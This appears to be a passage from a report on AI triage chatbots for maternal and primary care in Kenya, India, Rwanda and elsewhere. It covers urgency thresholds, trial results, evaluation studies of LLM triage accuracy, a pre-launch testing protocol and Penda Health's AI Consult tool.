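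Writing messages in Roman letters instead of native script lowered the accuracy score by 24 points out of 100 for some combinations of model and language. On average, the four best models recognised almost as many emergencies in Roman letters (about 65 percent) as in native script (about 67 percent). But the share of emergencies they labelled "insufficient information" rose from 12 to 19 percent, and the share of routine messages given that label rose from 13 to 25 percent. The harm therefore depends on how the service handles these messages. If a nurse reads them promptly, the result is extra work, but if they go to the end of the queue, the response to some emergencies will be delayed.

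Converting the messages into native script first removed nearly all of the gap for one model. Newer models may also handle unconverted messages better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier.

Triage chatbots have few examples to learn from in smaller languages. The first triage classifier for Lingala, a Central African language with over 45 million speakers, started from only 616 annotated descriptions of symptoms, according to *LinguaTriage*. Researchers can collect general text in such languages from the web, but people had to write the 3,000 sentences that *KinyaMed* needed, in which patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

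The type of phone limits the design too. SMS works on the cheapest phones without an internet connection, but a message to a phone that is switched off or out of range may arrive hours late, and the sender may not know. This is a good reason to call urgent patients instead. WhatsApp needs a smartphone and mobile data. Voice services can reach people who can't read, but the software must turn speech into text, which adds errors, and calls usually cost more than texts.

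Families also share phones, so a relative may see a reply about a pregnancy or HIV before the patient does. Sharing can also cause errors when the chatbot relies on a stored profile. If a pregnant woman's sister borrows the phone to ask about her own bleeding, the chatbot may apply the rules for the wrong stage of pregnancy.

### How PROMPTS handles a message

PROMPTS began in 2017 as a one-way service through which the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health texted pregnant women reminders about their appointments. The women wrote back with questions, which staff answered in the order they arrived. As the number of questions grew, a woman who was bleeding could wait behind others asking about food, so Jacaranda added AI to put urgent messages first.

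By September 2026 the service was receiving about 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). An estimated 700,000 people use it each year, and it works with public clinics in 24 of Kenya's 47 counties. A woman can join at a clinic or through a community health worker by giving her phone number, due date and preferred language. She then receives advice for her stage of pregnancy and can text questions for free in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two.

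A question goes through these steps:

1. Software assigns the message a topic and a level of priority. Gavi's *PROMPTS* (2024) describes a version with more than 200 topics, trained on 190,000 questions that people had labelled, with an accuracy of 85 percent.
2. If the message looks urgent, as about 7 percent do, it skips the automated reply and goes into a special queue. One of 18 nurses can then look at the woman's earlier questions and call her.
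3. If the message looks routine and the model is confident, the woman gets an automated answer.
4. If the model isn't confident, someone at the helpdesk answers.
5. A follow-up text asks the woman whether the reply answered her question.

An automated answer should also tell the patient when to seek care in person. IDRC, a Canadian funder, describes how PROMPTS advised a woman to drink more water, raise her legs, and visit a health centre if she started bleeding.

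Accounts differ on how much of this people check. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports automated guidance in about 86 percent of cases, and the Rockefeller Foundation puts the share that AI answers at about 70 percent. But Gavi reported that staff reviewed every suggested reply before it went out, while NPR describes nurses who monitor and audit the answers. The practice may have changed as the service grew. The difference matters because someone who reads every reply can notice an urgent message that the software rated as routine, whereas an audit may find it days later.

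In June 2022, Jacaranda introduced a new classifier with extra training to handle messages that mix English and Swahili. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early field tests the classifier was about 17 percent more accurate at predicting high-risk conditions and reduced the helpdesk's workload by about 12 percent.

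Correct triage is of little use if the reply is slow. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports that the response time in Ghana rose from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45 seconds within a month, although the usual monitors showed nothing offline. About 1,350 of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers (5 percent) had no recorded pregnancy status, and the system kept trying to process their records, which slowed the service for everyone. In 2024, some mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months, often repeating a question because the helpdesk was slow to answer. Jacaranda responded by training the model to answer more topics itself.

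When Vatsa and colleagues evaluated the platform, Jacaranda estimated its cost at 74 cents per mother for her whole time on it. By September 2025 the cost was about $2.50, according to *Jacaranda Health*, a profile by Mulago Foundation, one of Jacaranda's funders. Jacaranda listed messages, technology, enrolment and work with counties in the earlier estimate but not helpdesk staff, which may explain part of the difference. Counties paid about a tenth of the cost and donors the rest, and Jacaranda aimed to cut it to $1.50 per mother in 2026. A mother who joins four months before the birth might receive around 200 messages by her baby's first birthday, so $2.50 works out to about a cent per message.

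### Where to set the threshold

Software that rates urgency typically gives each message a score, such as an estimated probability that the case is urgent. People choose a threshold, and every message that scores above it goes to a nurse. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but produces more false alarms.

Based on NPR's figures, PROMPTS flags about 1,050 of its 15,000 daily messages. The number of those that are truly urgent isn't public, so the rest of this example uses assumed numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of all messages, or 150 a day, are truly urgent, and that the system flags 90 percent of them (its sensitivity). It then catches 135 urgent messages a day and misses 15. The other 915 flagged messages are false alarms, so about one in eight flagged messages is truly urgent.

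The next table shows what might happen at other thresholds. The sensitivities are again assumed.

| Messages flagged per day | Sensitivity | Urgent messages caught | Urgent messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (3%) | 80% | 120 | 30 | 330 |
| 1,050 (7%) | 90% | 135 | 15 | 915 |
| 2,250 (15%) | 96% | 144 | 6 | 2,106 |
| 15,000 (all) | 100% | 150 | 0 | 14,850 |

As the chatbot flags more messages, nurses have to read more of them to catch each additional emergency. Going from 450 to 1,050 flagged messages catches 15 more emergencies, or one for every 40 extra messages. Going from 1,050 to 2,250 catches 9 more, or one for every 133 extra messages. To catch the last 6, nurses would have to read every message the women send.

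The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that a message is urgent, flagging it reduces the expected harm when

p > F / (F + M)

where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed emergency. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / 100, or 1 percent. In the example, 2.5 percent of the messages between the 450 and 1,050 levels are urgent, so nurses should read them. Among the next 1,200 messages only 0.75 percent are urgent, so they fall below the threshold. If a miss is 199 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.5 percent and those 1,200 are worth reading too.

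The harm from a false alarm, however, depends on whether a nurse reviews it and how busy that nurse is. A nurse with time to spare spends a few minutes on it. If the queue is full, a woman who is bleeding waits longer because of it. If the chatbot sends patients to hospital without a nurse's review, each false alarm makes a family travel unnecessarily. A service that loses its nurses should therefore reconsider its threshold.

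Fixed rules involve the same trade-off, even though they have no score to adjust. If Noora's rule on burning urination no longer required a fever, it would catch some serious infections earlier but also flag every pregnant woman with mild discomfort.

Missed cases are also very hard to find. In the example, the 15 missed emergencies are among 13,950 unflagged messages, or about one in 930. Clinicians also don't fully agree on which messages are urgent. The two who independently labelled Noora's data agreed on 83 percent of the messages.

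### What the PROMPTS trial found

Vatsa and colleagues ran a randomised trial of PROMPTS from November 2021 to August 2022. It covered 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties and 6,139 pregnant women. Research staff invited women to join the service at half of the facilities, while women at the other half could still join on their own. About 85 percent of women at the facilities with invitations reported receiving advice messages, compared with 9 percent at the others. The researchers surveyed the women by phone late in pregnancy and seven to eight weeks after the birth.

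| Outcome | Facilities without the offer | Change with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly | 67% | +3.6 points |
| Number of preparations made for the birth | 1.33 | +0.13 |
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | +7.4 points |
| Mother examined at a postnatal visit | 54% | +6 points |
| Family planning discussed at a postnatal visit | 53% | +7 points |
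| Care sought for the mother's danger signs after birth | 14% | +2.1 points |
| Care sought for danger signs in pregnancy | 54% | +3 points (may be chance) |
| Care sought for the newborn's danger signs | 22% | +1 point (may be chance) |

The largest gains were in routine care after birth, which many Kenyan women don't get. Knowledge of danger signs after birth and in newborns didn't improve. The numbers of women who gave birth in a health facility and who breastfed exclusively were already very high and didn't increase. However, *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*, a summary by the research partner Innovations for Poverty Action, lists breastfeeding among the improvements.

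The most relevant outcome for triage is whether women seek care when something is wrong, and the effect on this was small. The combined score for all danger signs did not change significantly. Gavi reports that danger-sign messages made women 3.5 times as likely to seek treatment after birth, but that figure probably comes from an earlier trial at three facilities. In the larger trial, the share of women who sought treatment after birth rose from about 14 to 16 percent.

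Some of the other results are less certain than they look. Without adjustment for differences such as age, education and county, only the overall scores for knowledge and newborn care are clearly significant. The women reported all the outcomes themselves, and a woman who has just read that a nurse should examine her may be more likely to remember that one did. The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths.

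Comparisons between users and other women are much less reliable than the trial. Mulago Foundation notes that 88 percent of PROMPTS mothers report at least four antenatal visits, compared with 57 percent nationally. In the trial, however, 78 percent of women at facilities that did not offer PROMPTS also made four visits. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to differences between the women who join the service and those who don't.

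The trial tested the whole service, so it can't show what the AI contributed. Women who joined got 10 to 40 advice messages a month during pregnancy, appointment reminders and access to the helpdesk. The results suggest that the scheduled messages produced much of the benefit. Nearly all the improvements were in things the messages mentioned, while cervical cancer screening, which they didn't mention, stayed the same. Jacaranda's data also suggest that a quarter of the women who join never ask a question or answer one. Jacaranda introduced the classifier that Zhang and colleagues describe when the trial was nearly over, so the trial mostly tested older software.

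To test the AI, researchers could give every woman the same reminders, then randomly assign some to a helpdesk with automated triage and others to one where nurses answer in order of arrival. The time until a nurse reaches the truly urgent cases would be a more sensitive measure than the number of clinic visits.

At the higher cost of $2.50 each, enrolling 100 women costs $250 and leads to roughly 7 to 10 more of them getting the recommended postnatal visits, or about $25 to $35 per additional woman. At 74 cents each, it would have been $7 to $10. Both are cheap if the visits are useful, but the trial can't show how many illnesses the visits prevented.

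### Services in India, Ghana and Nigeria

Noora's new system handled 152,421 messages in its first few months and flagged 18.7 percent of them as emergencies, a much larger share than PROMPTS flags. Many of Noora's patients have just left hospital or have high-risk pregnancies, so more of their messages may really be urgent. The system only marks messages for the nurses, who decide what to do, and unlike PROMPTS, it never writes to patients.

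The nurses marked 17.8 percent of the flags as false alarms, whereas 38 percent of flags were false in the test on 427 messages. The test set evidently contained harder cases, because the system flagged 45 percent of it, but busy nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' corrections as a rough guide and plan a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service.

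*MATRI* (2026) describes a chatbot on another Indian WhatsApp platform, run by the company Nivi, for users who write in English, Hindi and Assamese. It answers routine questions about pregnancy and tells women with dangerous symptoms to seek care the same day or immediately, but it doesn't diagnose. Its developers tested it on 781 questions from the platform, so the published work covers its design more than its effect on patients.

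PROMPTS has expanded to parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania. Williams puts the total at 4.4 million mothers by 20 November 2026, most of them presumably in Kenya. In Nigeria, eHealth Africa and Jacaranda planned a pilot with 25,000 mothers in Kano State. Jacaranda has built versions for Twi and Hausa speakers, but translation alone isn't enough. Jacaranda's technology director told NPR that anyone who gave the Nigerian answer to a Kenyan question about nutrition would be laughed at.

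### Who the phone doesn't reach

To join the PROMPTS trial, a woman had to be at an antenatal clinic and have access to a mobile phone. About one in ten relied on someone else's phone. About 95 percent could read English or Swahili without difficulty, and on average participants lived 24 minutes from the clinic. The results may not apply to women who live far from a clinic or can't read. At the time, PROMPTS offered no audio for women with poor literacy or eyesight. Even among participants, only 37 percent often sent text messages.

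Some women drop out at each step. About 90 percent of pregnant women in Kenya get some antenatal care from a professional. If every clinic offered PROMPTS, 85 percent of those women joined and three-quarters of those who joined took an active part, PROMPTS would reach about 57 percent of pregnant women (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75). In 2025 it served about 40 percent, according to Mulago Foundation. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, a study of PROMPTS in informal settlements, found high enrolment overall, but some groups were less likely to join, and knowledge and behaviour did not improve consistently.

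WhatsApp services exclude more people because data is expensive and the most vulnerable patients often have no smartphone. Noora also recruits families during hospital stays, so it mostly misses women who give birth at home, and they may need advice most.

Some women who get the right advice can't follow it. Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions. Three in ten women in the Kenyan trial had no access to a motor vehicle to get to hospital, and only about a quarter could easily find 2,000 shillings (a little under $20) if someone in the household needed treatment.

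## Testing whether a chatbot's advice is right

A good triage chatbot gets patients with an emergency to care in time without sending many others on unnecessary trips. Evaluators can't fully measure this before launch, so they rely on simpler tests. In the simplest, the model answers exam questions. More demanding tests use written cases, real questions from health workers or patients, and lay people who use the chatbot themselves. The most demanding test compares the chatbot's advice with a clinician's findings from examining the same patient.

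### Exam questions

An exam question contains all the facts a doctor needs, in medical language, and usually lists the correct answer among a few options. LLMs do about as well as experts on such questions. A model that passes can probably identify the danger when a question describes a drowsy child who is breathing fast. The exam doesn't test whether the model would reply with a question about breathing when a father writes only that his son has been hot since yesterday.

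Most of these exams also come from rich countries. AfriMed-QA, a set of African multiple-choice questions in English, is an attempt to correct this. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* that models perform differently on African questions than on US exam questions, probably in part because diseases, symptoms and facilities differ.

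### Written cases

Doctors can also write descriptions of patients, agree on how urgently each patient needs care, and compare the chatbot's advice with their own. This measures triage directly and lets evaluators include plenty of emergencies, which are rare among ordinary messages.

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies, most of which used written cases. On average, these shares of cases got the right level of urgency:

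| Care the patient needs | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Lay people without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| A doctor, but not urgently | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care at home | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The LLMs, which were of the GPT-4 generation or older, recognised emergencies about as often as lay people did and rarely told anyone to stay at home. The figures come from different studies with different cases, so small differences between them mean little. One symptom checker, Symptomate, scored from 11.5 to 77.8 percent depending on the study, so the choice of cases may matter as much as the choice of software. Seventeen of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, mostly because invented textbook cases are clearer than what people type.

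Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 78 percent of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Asking several times and keeping the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 points, presumably because the models rate so many mild cases as too urgent. But the same method can miss an emergency that the model had correctly recognised in other answers.

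The guideline a chatbot is given can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. In *ALLMTS* (2026), an LLM alone chose the right level of care in 47 percent of cases, and in 90 percent when it received the relevant triage guideline with the case. On a set of 50 cases, the full system reached 98 percent, while five expert triage nurses averaged 94 percent. A health ministry could supply its own guideline in the same way, if the guideline relies on signs that a patient can describe in a message.

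### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the general public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its advice on how urgently patients needed care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 answers, while varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble reaching care. The paper's supplement lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking.

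The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52 percent, it chose C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). This figure, widely repeated in news reports, covers only a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The team tested four textbook emergencies separately.

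| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

If the total had included the textbook cases, the rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17 percent. The study shows that the chatbot recognised emergencies that were obvious from the start but often missed those in which a patient who could still talk was getting worse. In the asthma case, it pointed out an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing, then advised waiting, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences.

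Reassurance from friends or relatives also affected the advice. In cases where doctors would accept either of two levels, the answer changed 13 percent of the time with reassurance and 3 percent without it. This matters where a relative owns the phone and writes the message. A suicidal patient who mentioned taking pills got a crisis helpline banner in all 16 runs that gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Evaluators should therefore add harmless details to some cases and check that warnings still appear.

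OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors. OpenAI also said it designed the chatbot for follow-up questions, according to Advisory Board (2026). The test prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined this objection by running the published cases through six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the results were:

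| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The 50 percent figure makes the free-text answers look more careless than they were. They typically told the patient to see someone that day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared, which the graders counted as C. A doctor who checked two of these answers considered them safe and doubted that the asthma case had to count as an emergency. The advice itself may also have differed between formats, so it's impossible to tell from the study how much of the gap is due to scoring alone.

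These objections are good reasons not to quote the 52 percent as ChatGPT's rate of missed emergencies. The asthma case is still a concern because, whatever the format, the six models mostly failed to send the patient with only symptoms to the emergency department. Conditional advice is also less useful in a rural district. "Check your blood sugar, and go to hospital if it is high" works for someone with a glucose meter and a hospital nearby. Over SMS, the patient may not get a second message in time.

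Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in Australia. Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions, cases involving children, and languages other than English, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The companies have all released newer models since the retest. One of these, ChatGPT-5.5, under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions in a study of respiratory illness, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

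With so few emergencies, these rates are very uncertain, and repeating the same cases reduces that uncertainty less than adding new ones would. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) collected 415 answers about psychiatric emergencies, 23 of which (5.5 percent) were under-triaged. Because the answers came from only 28 cases, each put to 15 chatbots, the plausible range for that rate is 1.8 to 15.9 percent, rather than the 4 to 8 percent or so it would be if all 415 were independent. The chatbots also rated their own confidence as high in all 23 misses, so a service that used those ratings to send only low-confidence cases to a nurse would have caught none of them.

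### Real questions from Rwandan health workers

Rutunda and colleagues collected questions from the people who would use the advice. In four districts of Rwanda, 101 community health workers described patients in voice recordings in Kinyarwanda and asked what to do. They submitted 7,143 questions, and nurses accepted 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers, as did five LLMs. Six senior doctors graded the answers to a random sample of 524 questions on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The team dropped 18 questions on which the graders couldn't agree, which left 506.

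On questions in English, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B (an open medical model) 3.99. The general practitioners scored about 3.7. All five LLMs beat the local clinicians on every measure, and Gemini's lead over the general practitioners ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 points. An LLM answer cost about a third of a US cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's and $5.43 for a general practitioner's, though the clinicians' fees were probably higher than a regular service would pay. These models are several generations old, so current ones would probably score at least as well.

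This is encouraging evidence for giving health workers a source of advice. It doesn't show that an LLM would triage patients more safely, because none of the 11 measures assessed whether the answer gave the right level of urgency. An average can also hide rare but dangerous answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 97 excellent answers that score 4.6 and three that tell the parents of a convulsing child to wait until morning, which score 1. Its average is still 4.49, far above the 3.7 of a clinician who writes 100 brief but safe answers.

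The clinicians' answers were shorter, and Rutunda and colleagues think the graders preferred the LLMs' longer, more structured ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including what was important. Some of the missing detail may have mattered, but a health worker treating a sick child may act faster on a short answer.

The questions were also better than many that a chatbot would get. The health workers had a day's training in describing cases fully, and the nurses rejected about a fifth of the recordings, including inaudible ones and ones missing information a clinician would need. Linguists corrected the transcripts. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the models handle vague or badly transcribed messages. PATH's *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models* describes a more realistic follow-up in Rwanda,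 in which an LLM analyses recordings of health workers talking with their patients.

Similar studies elsewhere in Africa have the same limitation. In *Evaluating frontline health workers responses to patient inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues had 36 Nigerian health workers answer questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases. Local cases are an improvement over US exams because they reflect the illnesses and treatments found in a district.

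### What happens in other languages

In Kinyarwanda, the four usable LLMs scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English but still scored higher than the clinicians. Part of the gap between languages may be chance, because the graders scored a separate random sample of 105 questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda despite its medical training, and a developer who tested it only in English would have discovered this after launch.

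Answers in Kinyarwanda also cost about a quarter more than answers in English, because LLM providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and LLMs split Kinyarwanda words into more tokens. At less than half a cent per answer, this hardly matters. Translating the question into English first can improve the answer but takes time and can introduce errors. Linguists left unchanged only 21 percent of a local Kinyarwanda program's translations, compared with about 96 percent of GPT-4o's.

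Missed emergencies can rise substantially even when average quality drops only slightly. Evaluators therefore need to count them separately for each language and script, including the Roman-letter spelling that Khullar and colleagues studied in India. A chatbot that does well in Swahili or Hindi may still do badly in Lingala or Assamese.

### People using the chatbot

A chatbot can give correct advice and still not help, because the patient decides what to do with it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again.

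With Ada, the share of correct choices rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. With ChatGPT, it barely changed, going from 54.8 to 54.2 percent. Ada had rated 19 of the 27 cases correctly, so people who always followed it would have been right about 70 percent of the time. In interviews, some users said too much information overwhelmed them. The participants saw ready-made answers instead of chatting, so the trial tested how people use advice but not how well they describe their symptoms.

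In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested chatbots both alone and with users. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a comparison group, any source they liked, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45 percent of the time, no better than the comparison group. They often left important details out of their messages or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply.

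The participants weren't ill, and the models are now old. A newer model may ask better questions, but even doctors fail to use much of the good advice they get. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors with an AI assistant scored lower than the best LLMs alone because they left many of the assistant's appropriate suggestions out of their answers. There is no reason to expect a worried parent with a basic phone to use more of a chatbot's advice than the doctors did.

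*SymptomAI* (2026), by contrast, used people's real symptoms. It enrolled 40,000 Fitbit users, who described their symptoms to an AI agent and later reported their diagnoses. A self-reported diagnosis doesn't show how urgently someone needed care, and people who own a fitness tracker differ a lot from most patients in rural Rwanda.

### Patients whom a clinician examines

The best standard for checking a chatbot's advice is the judgment of a clinician who examines the patient without seeing that advice. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel's review includes a study by Chan and colleagues in which 581 patients at emergency departments and family practices entered their own symptoms. The study used the treating doctor's decision as the standard, and two outside doctors reviewed it. This design tests whether the software can reach the right answer from what patients type.

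In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' rating for 76.1 percent of about 1,500 patients, compared with 53.1 percent for the nurses and 47.0 percent for Grok 3. These figures measure agreement with the physicians, which is the same as accuracy only if the physicians are right.

The difference between agreeing with a health worker and being right is greater when the worker has less training. Suppose a village health team sees 100 feverish children, 10 of whom need hospital care, and refers 6 of those 10 and nobody else. A chatbot that refers the same 6 agrees with the team in every case but misses 4 children who need hospital care. A chatbot that refers all 10 and nobody else agrees with the team in only 96 cases. To find out which chatbot is better, an evaluator needs a more thorough examination, a malaria test or a follow-up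 call a week later.

Even this design misses people who never come to a clinic, including some who most need a triage chatbot to persuade them to go.

### Using AI to grade the answers

Human grading is expensive, at $9.17 per question in the Rwandan study. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers each asked one question per working day, checking all the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that rate. Generating those answers would cost less than $100,000 at the price of the LLM answers in Kinyarwanda.

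Evaluators therefore often use another LLM as the grader. LLMs can identify what a piece of advice recommends reasonably well. In the psychiatric study, an LLM sorted free-text advice by urgency and agreed with two human coders 82 percent of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other (83 percent). Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that their two AI graders disagreed on 11.5 percent of the free-text answers. On 24 answers chosen to include many difficult ones, the graders agreed with each other on only 13.

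Judging whether the advice is appropriate is harder. When the doctor in that study reviewed 15 disputed answers, their reading of what the model had recommended always matched at least one AI grader's, but their own view of the right level of care fell within the official answer range for only 6. An AI grader that applies the official range would reproduce that disagreement every time. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an AI grader's scores varied little between runs, but that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy because a grader can make the same mistake each time. It is safer to use AI to sort the answers and have clinicians read every apparent miss, along with a random sample of the rest.

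### A test to run before launch

The following protocol combines the useful parts of these studies. A small team with a few local clinicians could carry out most of it.

1. Define the levels of urgency in terms of what patients can do locally. "Within 24 hours" means little if the clinic is closed until Monday. Set the pass mark now, before anyone has seen results.
2. Collect at least 300 different emergencies and 700 other cases from local messages and clinic records, with names removed. Include early and ambiguous emergencies as well as obvious ones, and illnesses that are common locally, such as malaria.
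3. Have at least two clinicians who work in the area rate each case separately. Report how often they agree. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians gave the same rating only 63 percent of the time.
4. Get the messages in patients' own words, in every language and script the service will accept, with typing errors and missing details. If the service takes voice messages, use recordings.
5. Test the finished product, with its real instructions and on the phones that patients use. Let it ask questions, and prepare the patient's answers in advance so that every version gets the same ones. Run each case several times, and record the model version and date.
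6. Ask people from the communities concerned to use it. Tell them about a case aloud, so that they can't copy the text, and let them describe it to the chatbot themselves. Then ask what they would do. Give a randomly chosen comparison group the usual sources of help instead.
7. Try the chatbot with patients waiting at a few clinics. Clinicians examine them without seeing its advice, nobody's care depends on it, and staff call those who went home a week later.

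The team collects emergencies separately because a random sample contains so few. If 1 percent of messages are urgent, 1,000 random messages would include about 10 emergencies, and the team would need 30,000 to find 300.

Testing a chatbot on more emergencies gives a more precise estimate of its sensitivity. If it catches 45 of 50, its sensitivity is 90 percent, but the plausible range (the 95 percent confidence interval) is about 78 to 97 percent. If it catches 270 of 300, the range is about 86 to 93 percent. A ministry that wants to be reasonably sure that sensitivity is at least 90 percent should allow no more than 19 misses in 300. Even if a chatbot misses none of *n* emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5 percent for 60 emergencies and 1 percent for 300.

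These calculations require 300 different cases. Testing 20 cases in 15 wordings each would give a much wider range, as the psychiatric study shows. The test also needs enough emergency cases in each language to make a separate estimate for that language. Otherwise, the evaluator should say that the result for that language is uncertain.

The test contains a much higher share of emergencies than real use, so more of the chatbot's flags will be correct in the test than in practice. Suppose the chatbot flags 270 of the 300 emergencies in the test and 70 of the 700 other cases. Then 79 percent of its flags are correct (270 of 340). Suppose the service then receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are emergencies. At the same rates, the chatbot flags 90 emergencies and 990 other messages, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. The team needs the second figure to decide how many nurses to hire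 and where to set the urgency threshold.

The report to the ministry should list each missed emergency with the patient's words and the chatbot's reply. Six misses across six illnesses may be chance, but if all six involve children with the same breathing problem, the chatbot probably has a fault that the developers can fix before launch. They need new cases for the retest, because a chatbot corrected on the old ones will pass them.

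## Giving the AI to the health worker instead of the patient

A father at home can report that his son has a fever, but a clinical officer can also listen to the boy's chest and measure his oxygen level. Some health services therefore give the LLM to the health worker, who examines the patient and writes a note. The LLM comments on the note, and the worker decides what to change.

Giving the AI to the health worker avoids some of the problems of triage chatbots, because the description comes from someone with medical training, who can also reject bad advice if they recognise it. But the LLM still has only text to work with. If the health worker doesn't count a child's breaths, or doesn't write the number down, the LLM can at most point out that it is missing.

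### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers handle more than 1,000 visits a day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get comments and did so in only about 60 percent of visits.

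The current version, introduced in January 2025, runs by itself. The electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Whenever the officer finishes one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the LLM. The response takes less than three seconds on average and comes in one of three colours:

- green: no concerns, shown as a tick
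- yellow: a moderate concern, shown as a bell that the officer can open or ignore
- red: a possible danger to the patient, shown as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing

In one published example, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Officers can also acknowledge a red alert without changing anything.

The LLM is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Penda adapted it with written instructions, which include a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of problems for each colour. Newer models would have answered hard questions better, but they were slower, and Penda found that slow answers arrived after the officer had decided.

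Penda also considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions produced a red alert for nearly every gap in the patient's history, which would have taught officers to ignore the alerts. Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

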